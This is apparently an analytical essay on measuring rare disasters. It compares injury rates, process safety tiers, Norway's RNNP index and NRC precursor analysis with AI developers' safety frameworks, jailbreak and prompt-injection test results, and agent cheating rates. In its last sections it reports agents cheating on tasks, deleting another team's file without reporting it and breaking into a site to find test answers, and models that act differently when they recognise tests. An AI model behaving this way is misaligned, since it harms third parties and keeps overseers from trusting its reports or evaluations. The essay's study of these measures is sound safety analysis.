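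Disabling injuries still predicted deaths, and so did events that mines have to report even if nobody is hurt, such as roof falls, gas ignitions and fires that burn for more than half an hour. Each event predicted only a small increase in the odds of a death, but ten more of them predicted an increase of about 22%. The severity of injuries also predicted deaths. After allowing for hours worked, mines whose workers lost more than 100 days to injury in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with mines that lost none.

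This is good evidence that serious incidents help predict deaths, but weaker evidence about disasters, because nearly all the years with any deaths had only one, and the analysis counted an accident that killed many miners the same as an accident that killed one. The analysis also didn't measure harm to people living near the mine.

Another argument for a link is that good managers are careful about everything, so a company that prevents falls will also maintain its valves. Offshore studies give this some support, although they use surveys of workers rather than injury rates. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared 28 offshore installations using a survey of 2,188 people at an oil and gas company. Safety climate is roughly how seriously workers think their workplace takes safety, and installations where it was worse had more oil and gas leaks over the following year. The survey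 results also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) also found significant correlations between leaks and safety climate across the Norwegian offshore industry, after earlier attempts had been inconclusive.

With 28 installations, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, so the link in the 2011 study was probably not trivial. But installations with worse scores also had more leaks in the year before the survey. Poor safety may have caused the leaks, the leaks may have lowered workers' opinion of safety, or both.

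### What would make injury records useful

Some injuries do give information about the risk of disaster. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, looked at records held by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. In one case, two workers went to investigate an alarm without breathing equipment and inhaled chlorine. Water pumps and seals had failed, and the gas had flowed backwards through the water pipes to a tank that was open to the air. The company had studied the plant's hazards several times without noticing that this could happen. It reported the event as two injuries, and argued that it would not have had to report it if nobody had been hurt. In another case, a worker at a chemical plant fell from a roof, an accident that could have happened in any industry.

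An injury rate would be of little use unless it separated these two kinds of case. A company could count only injuries from leaks, burns and other process hazards, and researchers could test whether that count predicts later explosions at plants with similar hazards. But few single plants would have enough of these injuries to show a reliable trend. In the invented plant, injuries from leaks doubled from four to eight a year, but a change that small could easily be luck. It would be better to count the leaks themselves, because there would be more of them.

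Injury records underrepresent some dangers to outsiders. Clay and colleagues point out that an unstaffed gas compressor station can threaten its neighbours but will rarely injure a worker. Injury records may also make safeguards look more effective for the public than they are, since people who live nearby may not have access to a refuge that protects workers from toxic gas.

### A clean record for a changing AI product

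An AI developer can accumulate exposure much faster than a refinery. Suppose its agents have completed 300 million tasks without causing a catastrophe for any third party. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 million tasks. The record excludes a rate of one in a million under the same conditions, but if the agents run 3 billion tasks the following year, it is still compatible with 30 catastrophes in that year.

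Even that limit holds only if next year's agents resemble last year's. A refinery is mostly the same in its twenty-first year as in the previous twenty, but a developer may replace its model several times a year, connect it to new tools and sell it to new kinds of customers. If the newest model has run only 3 million of the 300 million tasks, its own record can't rule out a rate of one catastrophe in a million tasks, or 3,000 over the next 3 billion. If the new model differs little from the old ones, most of their record still applies, but how much applies is an engineering judgement that can't be made from the number of past tasks alone.

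The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose a flaw causes failures only after a widely used payment system changes its login process. The 300 million tasks completed before the change would not have revealed the flaw, and thousands of agents could then fail on the same day.

Harm to outsiders also may not reach the developer's records. The warehouse whose server crashed might never find out whose agent was responsible. If a developer learns of only one in ten of the catastrophes its agents cause, having none on record after n tasks puts the upper limit on the rate at 30 ÷ n rather than 3 ÷ n. For the 300 million tasks, that is one in 10 million. People would notice a catastrophe that killed hundreds in one place, even if investigators took a long time to trace it to an agent. But losses spread across thousands of small businesses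 could be just as large in total without anyone adding them up.

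## How do hazardous industries measure disasters too rare to count?

Twenty years without a disaster show only that a plant probably averages fewer than one every seven years. To learn more, its managers have to count something that happens more often and can lead to a disaster. Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators* gives a rule for choosing what to count.

### Activity, test failures and failures in use

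Hopkins sorts process safety indicators into three types. For alarms, the first type measures a plant's own safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule. The second counts the alarms that fail during those tests, and the third counts the alarms that fail in use, such as when a tank overfills and no alarm sounds.

Suppose a plant has 200 critical alarms and plans to test each one every month, or 2,400 tests a year. Staff complete 2,280 (95%) of the tests on time, and the alarm fails in 57 of those. In the same year, 40 real situations should set off an alarm, and in one of them the alarm fails.

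The 95% figure measures how punctually a plant carries out its tests. A plant could fall behind on testing even though all its alarms work, and one that tests on time could find that a quarter of its alarms don't. The three measures that BP left blank in its 2009 scorecard also tracked activity, so even complete figures could not have shown whether equipment passed its inspections.

Hopkins considers failures in use the best guide to safety, because a real incident has already got past at least one safeguard. But one failure a year is too few to show a trend, and three the next year could be bad luck. He therefore recommends moving back along the chain of causes "only so far as is necessary to identify countable occurrences". At this plant, moving back one step, to failed tests, is enough. With 57 failed tests in a year, the long-run annual average is probably between 44 and 74, so a rise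 to 90 would be hard to explain by chance.

Each step back from the disaster itself to an earlier warning sign requires another assumption. Test failures are a good guide to real failures only if the tests resemble real emergencies. The weekly tests of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer could not reveal hidden faults in its emergency systems, so even a perfect test record would not have shown that those systems worked. Counting completed tests is useful only if staff do them properly, and a bonus for finishing more tests can encourage them to rush.

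If the harm itself is frequent, it can be counted directly, without relying on indirect measures. Hopkins's example is Chinese coal mining, which by his figure was killing well over 10,000 miners a year. If the mines carried out more safety audits but just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

The rule is for measuring trends, but some warnings happen too rarely to form a trend. Before the Longford gas plant exploded, an incident of abnormally low temperature there should have alerted its managers. Hopkins thinks companies should look for such events and act on each one, even if they don't track them as an indicator.

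### The dispute over leading and lagging indicators

The Baker Panel, the independent panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the Texas City explosion, criticised the company's reliance on lagging indicators, arguing that they prompt corrective action only after an accident, whereas leading indicators give feedback beforehand. But the measure it most wanted BP to adopt was a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and injuries from process hazards, all of which it classed as lagging indicators.

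Hopkins thinks the panel's recommendation was better than its theory. Texas City had several hundred losses of containment a year, so managers could have used the count to tell whether safety management was getting better or worse well before a disaster. BP's internal investigation of the accident had come close to the same view, calling for "leading indicators, or at least lagging indicators of relevant, more frequent incidents".

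The UK Health and Safety Executive took a different approach in its 2006 guide, *Developing process safety indicators*. According to Risktec's *Measuring safety*, the guide followed an investigation of an incident at BP's Grangemouth site in 2000. It treats a plant's safeguards as layers that may each have holes, and recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for every important system of safeguards, such as alarms or maintenance. This makes it harder for good overall numbers to hide a weak safeguard from managers.

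Hopkins admired the method but found that the guide used the two labels inconsistently. The table applies his analysis to the alarms.

| What the plant counts | Under the guide's formal definitions | In most of its examples | When it contrasts inputs with outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests done on schedule | Neither | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
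| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

He concluded that the labels matter little and that an indicator should show how well the safeguards work. The journal *Safety Science* published a special issue of responses to his paper, and specialists still disagree about the terms.

The Baker Panel's concern about timing is most convincing for emergency equipment. A blowout preventer may face its first real emergency on the day of the disaster, when it is too late to learn that it doesn't work, so managers would have to rely on tests. Hopkins's rule leads to the same advice, because a device that is rarely needed can't fail in use often enough for managers to count the failures.

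### Four tiers of process safety events

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that US refineries and chemical companies had no effective system of process safety indicators. In 2007 it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a national standard. According to API's account, companies that had process safety measures at the time defined them differently, and some judged process safety by their injury records.

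The resulting standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems and other near misses, such as a rise in pressure that triggers an automatic shutdown. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management, including audit results and observations of staff at work.

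The table gives the main criteria for the top two tiers, and an event needs to meet only one of them. The criteria come from the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) by CCPS, the chemical engineering profession's centre for process safety. CCPS aligned the guide with the standard's third edition.

| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury to a worker | Death or days away from work | Recordable injury |
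| Injury to an outsider | Death or admission to hospital | No criterion |
| Effect on the neighbourhood | Official order to evacuate or shelter, even as a precaution | No criterion |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost to the company of at least $100,000 | Direct cost of $2,500 to $100,000 |
| Release within an hour | At least a set quantity, which depends on the substance | A smaller quantity, within set limits |

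The fourth edition adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation, as API (2026) announced in August.

The process must also have played a direct part. If a worker falls off a ladder beside a reactor, the fall doesn't count, but if escaping chemicals caused the fall, it does.

Companies calculate a rate per 200,000 hours worked for each of the top two tiers, as they do for injuries. Hours worked are a questionable measure of exposure for this purpose. If a refinery automated half its jobs and had the same number of leaks, its rate would double.

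Companies also score the severity of each Tier 1 event, giving it 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories: human health, fire damage, size of release, effect on the community and off-site environmental damage. One worker's death scores 9 points, while one outsider's death scores 27, as many as the deaths of several workers.

But 27 is also the maximum for any category, so an event that kills one neighbour gets the same health score as one that kills 5,000. An event can score at most 135 points in total, the same as 135 of the mildest Tier 1 events combined. A company could therefore reduce its total score by preventing minor events while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

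Some harm to outsiders isn't enough to place an event in either tier. If doctors treat a neighbour and send them home, the injury doesn't count, although the release might be large enough to count anyway. The threshold for fires is based on the direct cost to the company. The guide also excludes lorries and trains in transit, so these figures would not include a tanker spill in a town.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) accepted the standard in October 2022, 15 years after asking for it, but had reservations about who wrote it. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the drafting committee included no community leaders, regulators, environmental groups or scientific specialists, and nobody from other industries experienced with indicators. API had invited wide participation, but membership was voluntary. Three labour unions had seats but withdrew in August 2009,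 according to slides that Keim presented to the Board for API.

The people who live beside refineries had no representatives on the committee that decided which events to count. API recommends publishing only the Tier 1 and 2 figures because it considers Tier 3 and 4 indicators specific to each facility. Keim argued that organisations need precisely defined indicators to compare themselves with one another. That is a good reason not to rank refineries by their overdue inspections, but a weaker reason to withhold the trend in a single refinery's overdue inspections from its neighbours, who learn of trouble only after something has escaped.

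### Weighting events by how close they came to disaster

The severity points mainly reflect what an event did. A company can instead weight each event by the chance that it would have become a disaster, and add up the results:

expected disasters a year = n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + …

Here n is the number of events of one kind in a year, and p is the chance that an event of that kind turns into a disaster. Suppose a plant has 40 small leaks, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and three serious ones, each with a chance of 1 in 100:

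40 × 0.0001 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.004 + 0.03 = 0.034

This is one disaster about every 29 years. The three serious leaks account for 88% of the risk. If the plant prevents half of its small leaks, total leaks fall by 47%, from 43 to 23, but the risk falls by only 6%. One additional serious leak would raise the number of leaks by 2% and the risk by 29%.

The weighted figure is more relevant than a simple count, but also less stable. A plant that has three serious leaks in one year could have a long-run average of anywhere from one to nearly nine a year. If by luck it had none the next year, its weighted figure would fall from 0.034 to 0.004 without any improvement in safety.

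The result also depends heavily on the estimated chances. If a serious leak actually has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total is 0.007, and the small leaks account for more than half of it. The total also leaves out any path to disaster that nobody has thought of.

To allow for disasters of different sizes, an analyst can multiply each term by the expected loss, but must again decide whose loss to count. Suppose a plant has three leaks that could each kill ten workers and nobody else, and one toxic leak that could kill two workers and 200 townspeople. Each of the four has a 1 in 100 chance of causing those deaths. If the analyst counts only workers, the three leaks represent 0.3 expected deaths and the toxic leak 0.02. If the analyst counts everyone, the toxic leak represents 2.02 and becomes by far the most urgent. Anyone applying the formula to AI agents would also have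 to decide whose losses to count.

### Norway's measurement of offshore risk

Norway has used a formula of this kind for 25 years. In the late 1990s, unions and regulators feared offshore work was becoming more dangerous, while company managers said safety had never been better. Regulators started a project, now known as RNNP, to establish the facts. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes the method, which Vinnem helped to develop, and Vinnem also edited the project's early reports.

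Each year, companies report precursors such as gas leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second, loss of control over wells, ships on a collision course and structural damage. Analysts weight each event by the number of deaths they would expect from it, given its severity and the type of installation, then divide the total by hours worked. The published figure is an index, set at 100 for 2005, with a three-year average to smooth out yearly jumps.

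The weights are fixed for ordinary events, but analysts assess especially serious ones individually. The regulator, Havtil (2026), reports one such event in 2025, when water mixed with gas burst up through the drill floor during a cutting operation and the gas spread quickly to several areas. Of that year's 15 well-control incidents, 14 were in the lowest category, but the serious one was enough to raise the weighted risk from wells.

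Havtil counted 32 precursors in 2025, the same as in 2024. With numbers this small, the counts for two years would have to differ by about 16 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Vinnem notes that there are too few precursors to publish the index for each company. The method can therefore show a national trend but can't identify which operator is heading for a disaster.

RNNP also includes the other kinds of measure Hopkins described. Companies report how often safeguards, which safety engineers call barriers, fail in tests. In 2025 the average failure rate exceeded the industry's own norm for several kinds of valve, including those that spray water on fires. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled from the year before, even though the weighted index fell slightly. Havtil reported in a press release that more than 40% of the workers surveyed thought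 inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. The index could not have shown these problems, because neglected equipment adds nothing to it until an incident happens.

The index covers danger to people on the installations, and separate indicators cover the helicopter flights that take them there. A blowout like Macondo would count in the index only through the deaths expected on the rig, not through the oil that reached the coast. Havtil publishes a separate report on spills to the sea.

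### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weights precursors by a different outcome, damage to the reactor core. Core damage can lead to a release of radiation, so this measure can give warning of danger to the public without counting injuries. The NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme after an expert committee recommended such analysis in 1978 and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979.

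*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely an event at a nuclear plant was to lead to core damage. Plants must report certain events to the commission, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as clearly minor. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, which contains the possible sequences of failures and their probabilities. In the model, they mark the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, then calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would also have gone wrong.

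If the event was a disturbance such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If a piece of equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability while it lasted. Suppose that a plant normally has a core damage risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which rises to 5 in 100,000 while an emergency generator is broken. If the generator is broken for three months, the added risk is:

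(0.00005 − 0.00001) × 0.25 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

An event generally counts as a precursor at a probability of 1 in a million and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. For example, if one generator could not have started for a month and another was out for maintenance during five of those days, they assess those five days separately because the plant was much more vulnerable then.

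The highest score in the programme's list of significant precursors is 4 in 10, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling, and operators had to cool the reactor with other pumps. No core was damaged, so a count of damaged cores would not have included the fire.

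The method is weak on fires and floods that start inside the plant, because most of the plant models still omit them. Analysts have to judge those risks from other information.

Risk is spread as unevenly across actual precursors as in the invented example. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carries about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

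### What has changed since Texas City

API's figures for US refineries begin in 2011, six years after the explosion. The table shows selected years from data published by API.

| Year | Refineries reporting | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2861 |
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2018 | 100 | 91 | 0.0560 | 281 | 0.1728 |
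| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |

The rate of Tier 1 events fell by 47% between 2011 and 2024, but most of that drop came in the first year. The first-year drop was too large to be chance, though suspiciously fast for an improvement in pipes and valves. Companies may have been learning how to classify events, and the group of refineries changed slightly. From 2012 to 2024, the number of Tier 1 events fell by 16, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14.

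The evidence of a decline is stronger for Tier 2 events, which fell by 81 over the same 12 years, when chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 23. But a change of definition may explain part of the decline. In 2021 the standard moved outdoor spills of strong acids and alkalis from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and stopped counting spills of moderate ones. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled.

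API warns that a change from one year to the next is generally not statistically significant, so it publishes a five-year average, its preferred measure. It says its averages have levelled off in recent years.

None of these figures can show what the standard itself achieved, because there are no comparable figures from before it and no group of similar refineries that went without it. After Texas City, companies also faced new scrutiny from investigators and had strong reasons to repair equipment whether or not they counted leaks. Serious process accidents still happen in the wider industry. Explosions, fires and burns caused 41% of the 32 deaths that oil and gas producers recorded worldwide in 2024, according to JPT's *Report Presents Complex Safety Picture as Fatalities Rise but Fatality Rate Dips*.

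The nuclear record shows a clearer improvement in near misses. The NRC list, published in July 2024, has more than 30 significant precursors from before 1980, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s, one from 2002 and none since. That is strong evidence that US reactors now come close to core damage less often. But the programme began alongside other reforms after Three Mile Island, so its own contribution is unknown.

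Hunter reports that the past decade had the fewest precursors of any ten-year period in the programme and no significant upward trend, and takes this as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively. But two events made up most of the risk, so a real increase could easily have gone undetected. Failures of emergency generators produced 16 precursors in the latest three years, equal to the highest number on record.

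In Norway, precursors fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to fewer than 40 by 2013, far more than chance could explain. Vinnem credits the project with ending the argument over whether a problem existed, so that companies and unions could work on it. That is plausible, but the government's goal, adopted in 2001, of making Norway's oil industry a world leader in safety may also have contributed. Serious injuries roughly halved over the same period, so the improvement was not confined to major hazards.

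Progress then stopped, so publishing a good indicator every year was not enough to keep the risk falling. Vinnem suspects the fall in oil prices was responsible, because companies renegotiated their suppliers' contracts on harsher terms, but says nobody has established a causal link.

Major accidents are too rare to test the project. By the project's definition, Norway's offshore installations have had none since 1990, more than a decade before its first report. By the rule of three, 35 years without a major accident are compatible with a true rate as high as one every 12 years, so even a large reduction in risk since 2001 could fail to show up in the accident record.

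## What do AI developers measure, and whose harm does it register?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the disasters they want to prevent and how they will test for them. Most of these disasters would harm the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of "property damages or losses" in a single incident. This definition applies regardless of who employs the victims or owns the property, so it is closer to Guide 51's definition of risk, which is based on harm, than to ISO 31000's, which is based on an organisation's objectives.

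This is an advantage over the injury rate, which covers only the workforce. But a framework can describe the relevant disaster while the company tracks numbers that have little to do with it. BP had a severity scale that went up to accidents killing 100 or more people, yet its Gulf managers still watched injuries and small spills.

### Definitions of severe harm

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the frameworks of 12 companies. The study was done for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The table combines definitions quoted in the paper with the one from OpenAI's newer document.

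| Framework | Harm to prevent |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses in a single incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
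| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aims for safeguards that make it highly unlikely that people can use a model to greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm.

OpenAI's two definitions set very different thresholds. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be ten times the threshold in the newer document but would fall short of the "thousands" in the older one. OpenAI (2026) says that the older document is still the foundation of its approach and that the newer one applies parts of it to specific legal duties.

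Because the limit applies to a single incident, it can also miss large losses to outsiders that are spread across many incidents. If AI agents crashed the servers of 5,000 small warehouses on different days, and each warehouse lost $400,000, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. xAI's definition also covers only deliberate attacks. In xAI's framework, Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent limit for harm from a model that escapes human control.

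### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

A limit on deaths is of little use day to day, because counting deaths reveals a failure only after it has happened. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, proposes a way to turn the limit into numbers that a developer can track. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably a maximum probability per year of a given amount of harm. It then chooses measurable proxies for the level of risk, called key risk indicators, and for how well the safeguards work, called key control indicators.

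Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level, or development has to stop until it does. In the researchers' fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs level 3 protection against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The researchers acknowledge that linking test scores to risk is still difficult.

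The following invented example shows how the pairs work. Suppose that the danger is an attacker who uses a model to help make a weapon:

expected catastrophes a year = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that an attempt with the model's help succeeds

If there are 200 serious attempts a year, safeguards fail 1% of the time, and 0.5% of the attempts that get past them succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is 200 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 5%, the safeguards must fail no more than 0.1% of the time to keep the risk from rising. Once a company has fixed its risk tolerance, each level of capability therefore requires a minimum level of protection.

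The developer does not control the number of attempts. If it doubles, so does the risk, even if the model and its safeguards have not changed. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking external indicators, such as how much criminals use language models for cybercrime.

The measures that developers and outside testers use today fall into four families.

| Family | Event counted | Exposure | Whose harm the event stands for |
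| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | The model completes a harmful task | Test attempts | Mainly outsiders |
| Safeguards | The model gives help it should refuse, or obeys an attacker's hidden instructions | Attacks | Users or outsiders, depending on the attack |
| Behaviour | An agent cheats or exceeds its permissions | Test runs | Often the user or deployer |
| Real use | A monitor or a person reports a problem | Monitored activity | Anyone whose harm comes to the company's attention |

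### Tests of dangerous capability

A capability test measures what a model could do if nobody stopped it. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network that contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

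The owner of a real network would be a third party, so this test measures a serious hazard to outsiders. The nearest industrial equivalent is the quantity of toxic gas a plant stores, which shows how much harm is possible but not how often the gas will escape. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and notes that the results do not reflect performance with them active.

Success in such a test is more informative than failure. A model that can break into a network in 5% of attempts has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row, and testers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. An attacker who makes 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. OpenAI's governance framework partly accounts for this problem by treating the ability testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what people may later achieve with it.

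Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities, because a model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

OpenAI sorts the results into levels. A model reaches Critical, the top level for cybersecurity, if it can do either of two things without human help. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. Both criteria describe a model's capabilities, regardless of how often anyone uses them.

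The same is true of the levels for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI's governance framework defines this danger partly through conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, all of which have victims. But the levels depend on how well a model completes complex projects and avoids detection. A model's level might indicate that it could harm outsiders, but not whether it had begun to.

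For harmful manipulation, such as operations to influence an election, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If so, the protection of third parties depends mostly on what the company notices once people are using the model.

### Tests of safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers try to get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt.

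| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These failures are relevant to outsiders, who would make up most of the victims of a chemical or biological attack. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

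1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker would have an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's chemical weapons safeguards within 12 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra's within 50. Astra's lower failure rate slows the attack, which gives the company more time to notice it and block the account.

The assumption of independent attempts is unrealistic, because some attackers are much better than others. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. About a quarter of the contestants, 1,179 people, made all 157,308 successful attempts, an average of 133 each. The other three-quarters never succeeded. The overall rate therefore describes neither group well, which matters because a safeguard against mass murder has to stop the most skilled people who want to commit it.

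OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a measure better suited to this problem. OpenAI gave an automated attacker a set number of attempts, let it adapt to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. This measures the chance of at least one failure, which matters more than the average failure rate when a single failure could be catastrophic.

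OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards that protect its products, such as classifiers that detect dangerous conversations. The real system should therefore be safer than the test results suggest, but how much safer depends on how often the model and the other safeguards fail on the same attacks. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against a model and a classifier misses 5%. If the two failures are unrelated, 0.05% of attacks get through both. If the classifier misses every attack that succeeds against the model, 1% get through, which is 20 times as many.

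In another kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that somebody's AI agent will read and obey them. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if the number of attacks rose twentyfold, more would succeed than before.

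A successful prompt injection might make an agent send its user's private files to the attacker, or make it act against a stranger. Each counts as one failure, so the failure rate could stay the same while harm shifted from users to outsiders.

Many of OpenAI's other tests cover serious harms to users rather than to third parties. They check how a model responds to people at risk of self-harm, and whether it keeps to stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance for teenagers. OpenAI also builds the tests around cases its models have handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so multiplying them by the number of conversations would not give a reliable estimate of how many people come to harm.

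### Tests of behaviour

Capability and jailbreak tests mainly measure what people could do with a model, while behaviour tests measure what the model does when its user has asked for something harmless. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its tracker lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

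*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The victims were colleagues of the user, so a company could class the event as an internal nuisance. If the store had belonged to several companies, the same action would have harmed an outsider. Both cases would count equally towards the cheating rate, as would a fudged test score.

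Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. This resembles Heinrich's belief that minor accidents predict major ones, and both depend on whether small and large events have the same causes.

There is better reason to expect common causes between a model's cheating and a disaster than between a worker's fall and a refinery explosion. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is cheating on a much larger scale. The same article describes Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But neither example shows how much a model's risk of causing a disaster falls when its cheating rate drops from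 8% to 0.8%. Gray Swan's figures suggest that progress in one area does not carry over fully to another. Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but jailbreaks for biological weapons work on it only about twice as often.

The number of runs is another limit. Testers run each version of a scenario five times, for at least 125 runs per model. One cheating run in 125 would be 0.8%, so the best scores may come from only a handful of events. A test of this size can reliably separate a model that cheats in 1% of runs from one that cheats in 50%, but it would almost certainly miss something that happens once in a million tasks. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 million runs with no cases to rule out a rate that high.

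OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a larger test of its own, which simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is useful evidence of improvement between models. But even if some dangerous behaviour never appeared in 54,000 tasks, it could still happen once in 18,000 tasks, or 5,000 times in 90 million.

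Such calculations also rely on a model behaving the same in tests as in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model were more careful when it recognised a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be misleadingly low, however many runs the testers carried out. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra system card six days after release, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

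### Monitoring of real use

Monitoring avoids the problem of unrealistic tests because it covers what models do for real users. OpenAI now monitors all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates software tools. Inside the company, the system can alert staff, who can stop a task. This coverage could catch behaviour too rare to show up in any test, such as an agent entering a stranger's server.

OpenAI estimated in August that its new internal monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Staff halt the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. These figures describe effort and speed of response, so in Hopkins's scheme they would be measures of safety activity, like the share of alarm tests a plant carries out on time.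 They would not show how many dangerous actions the monitor misses.

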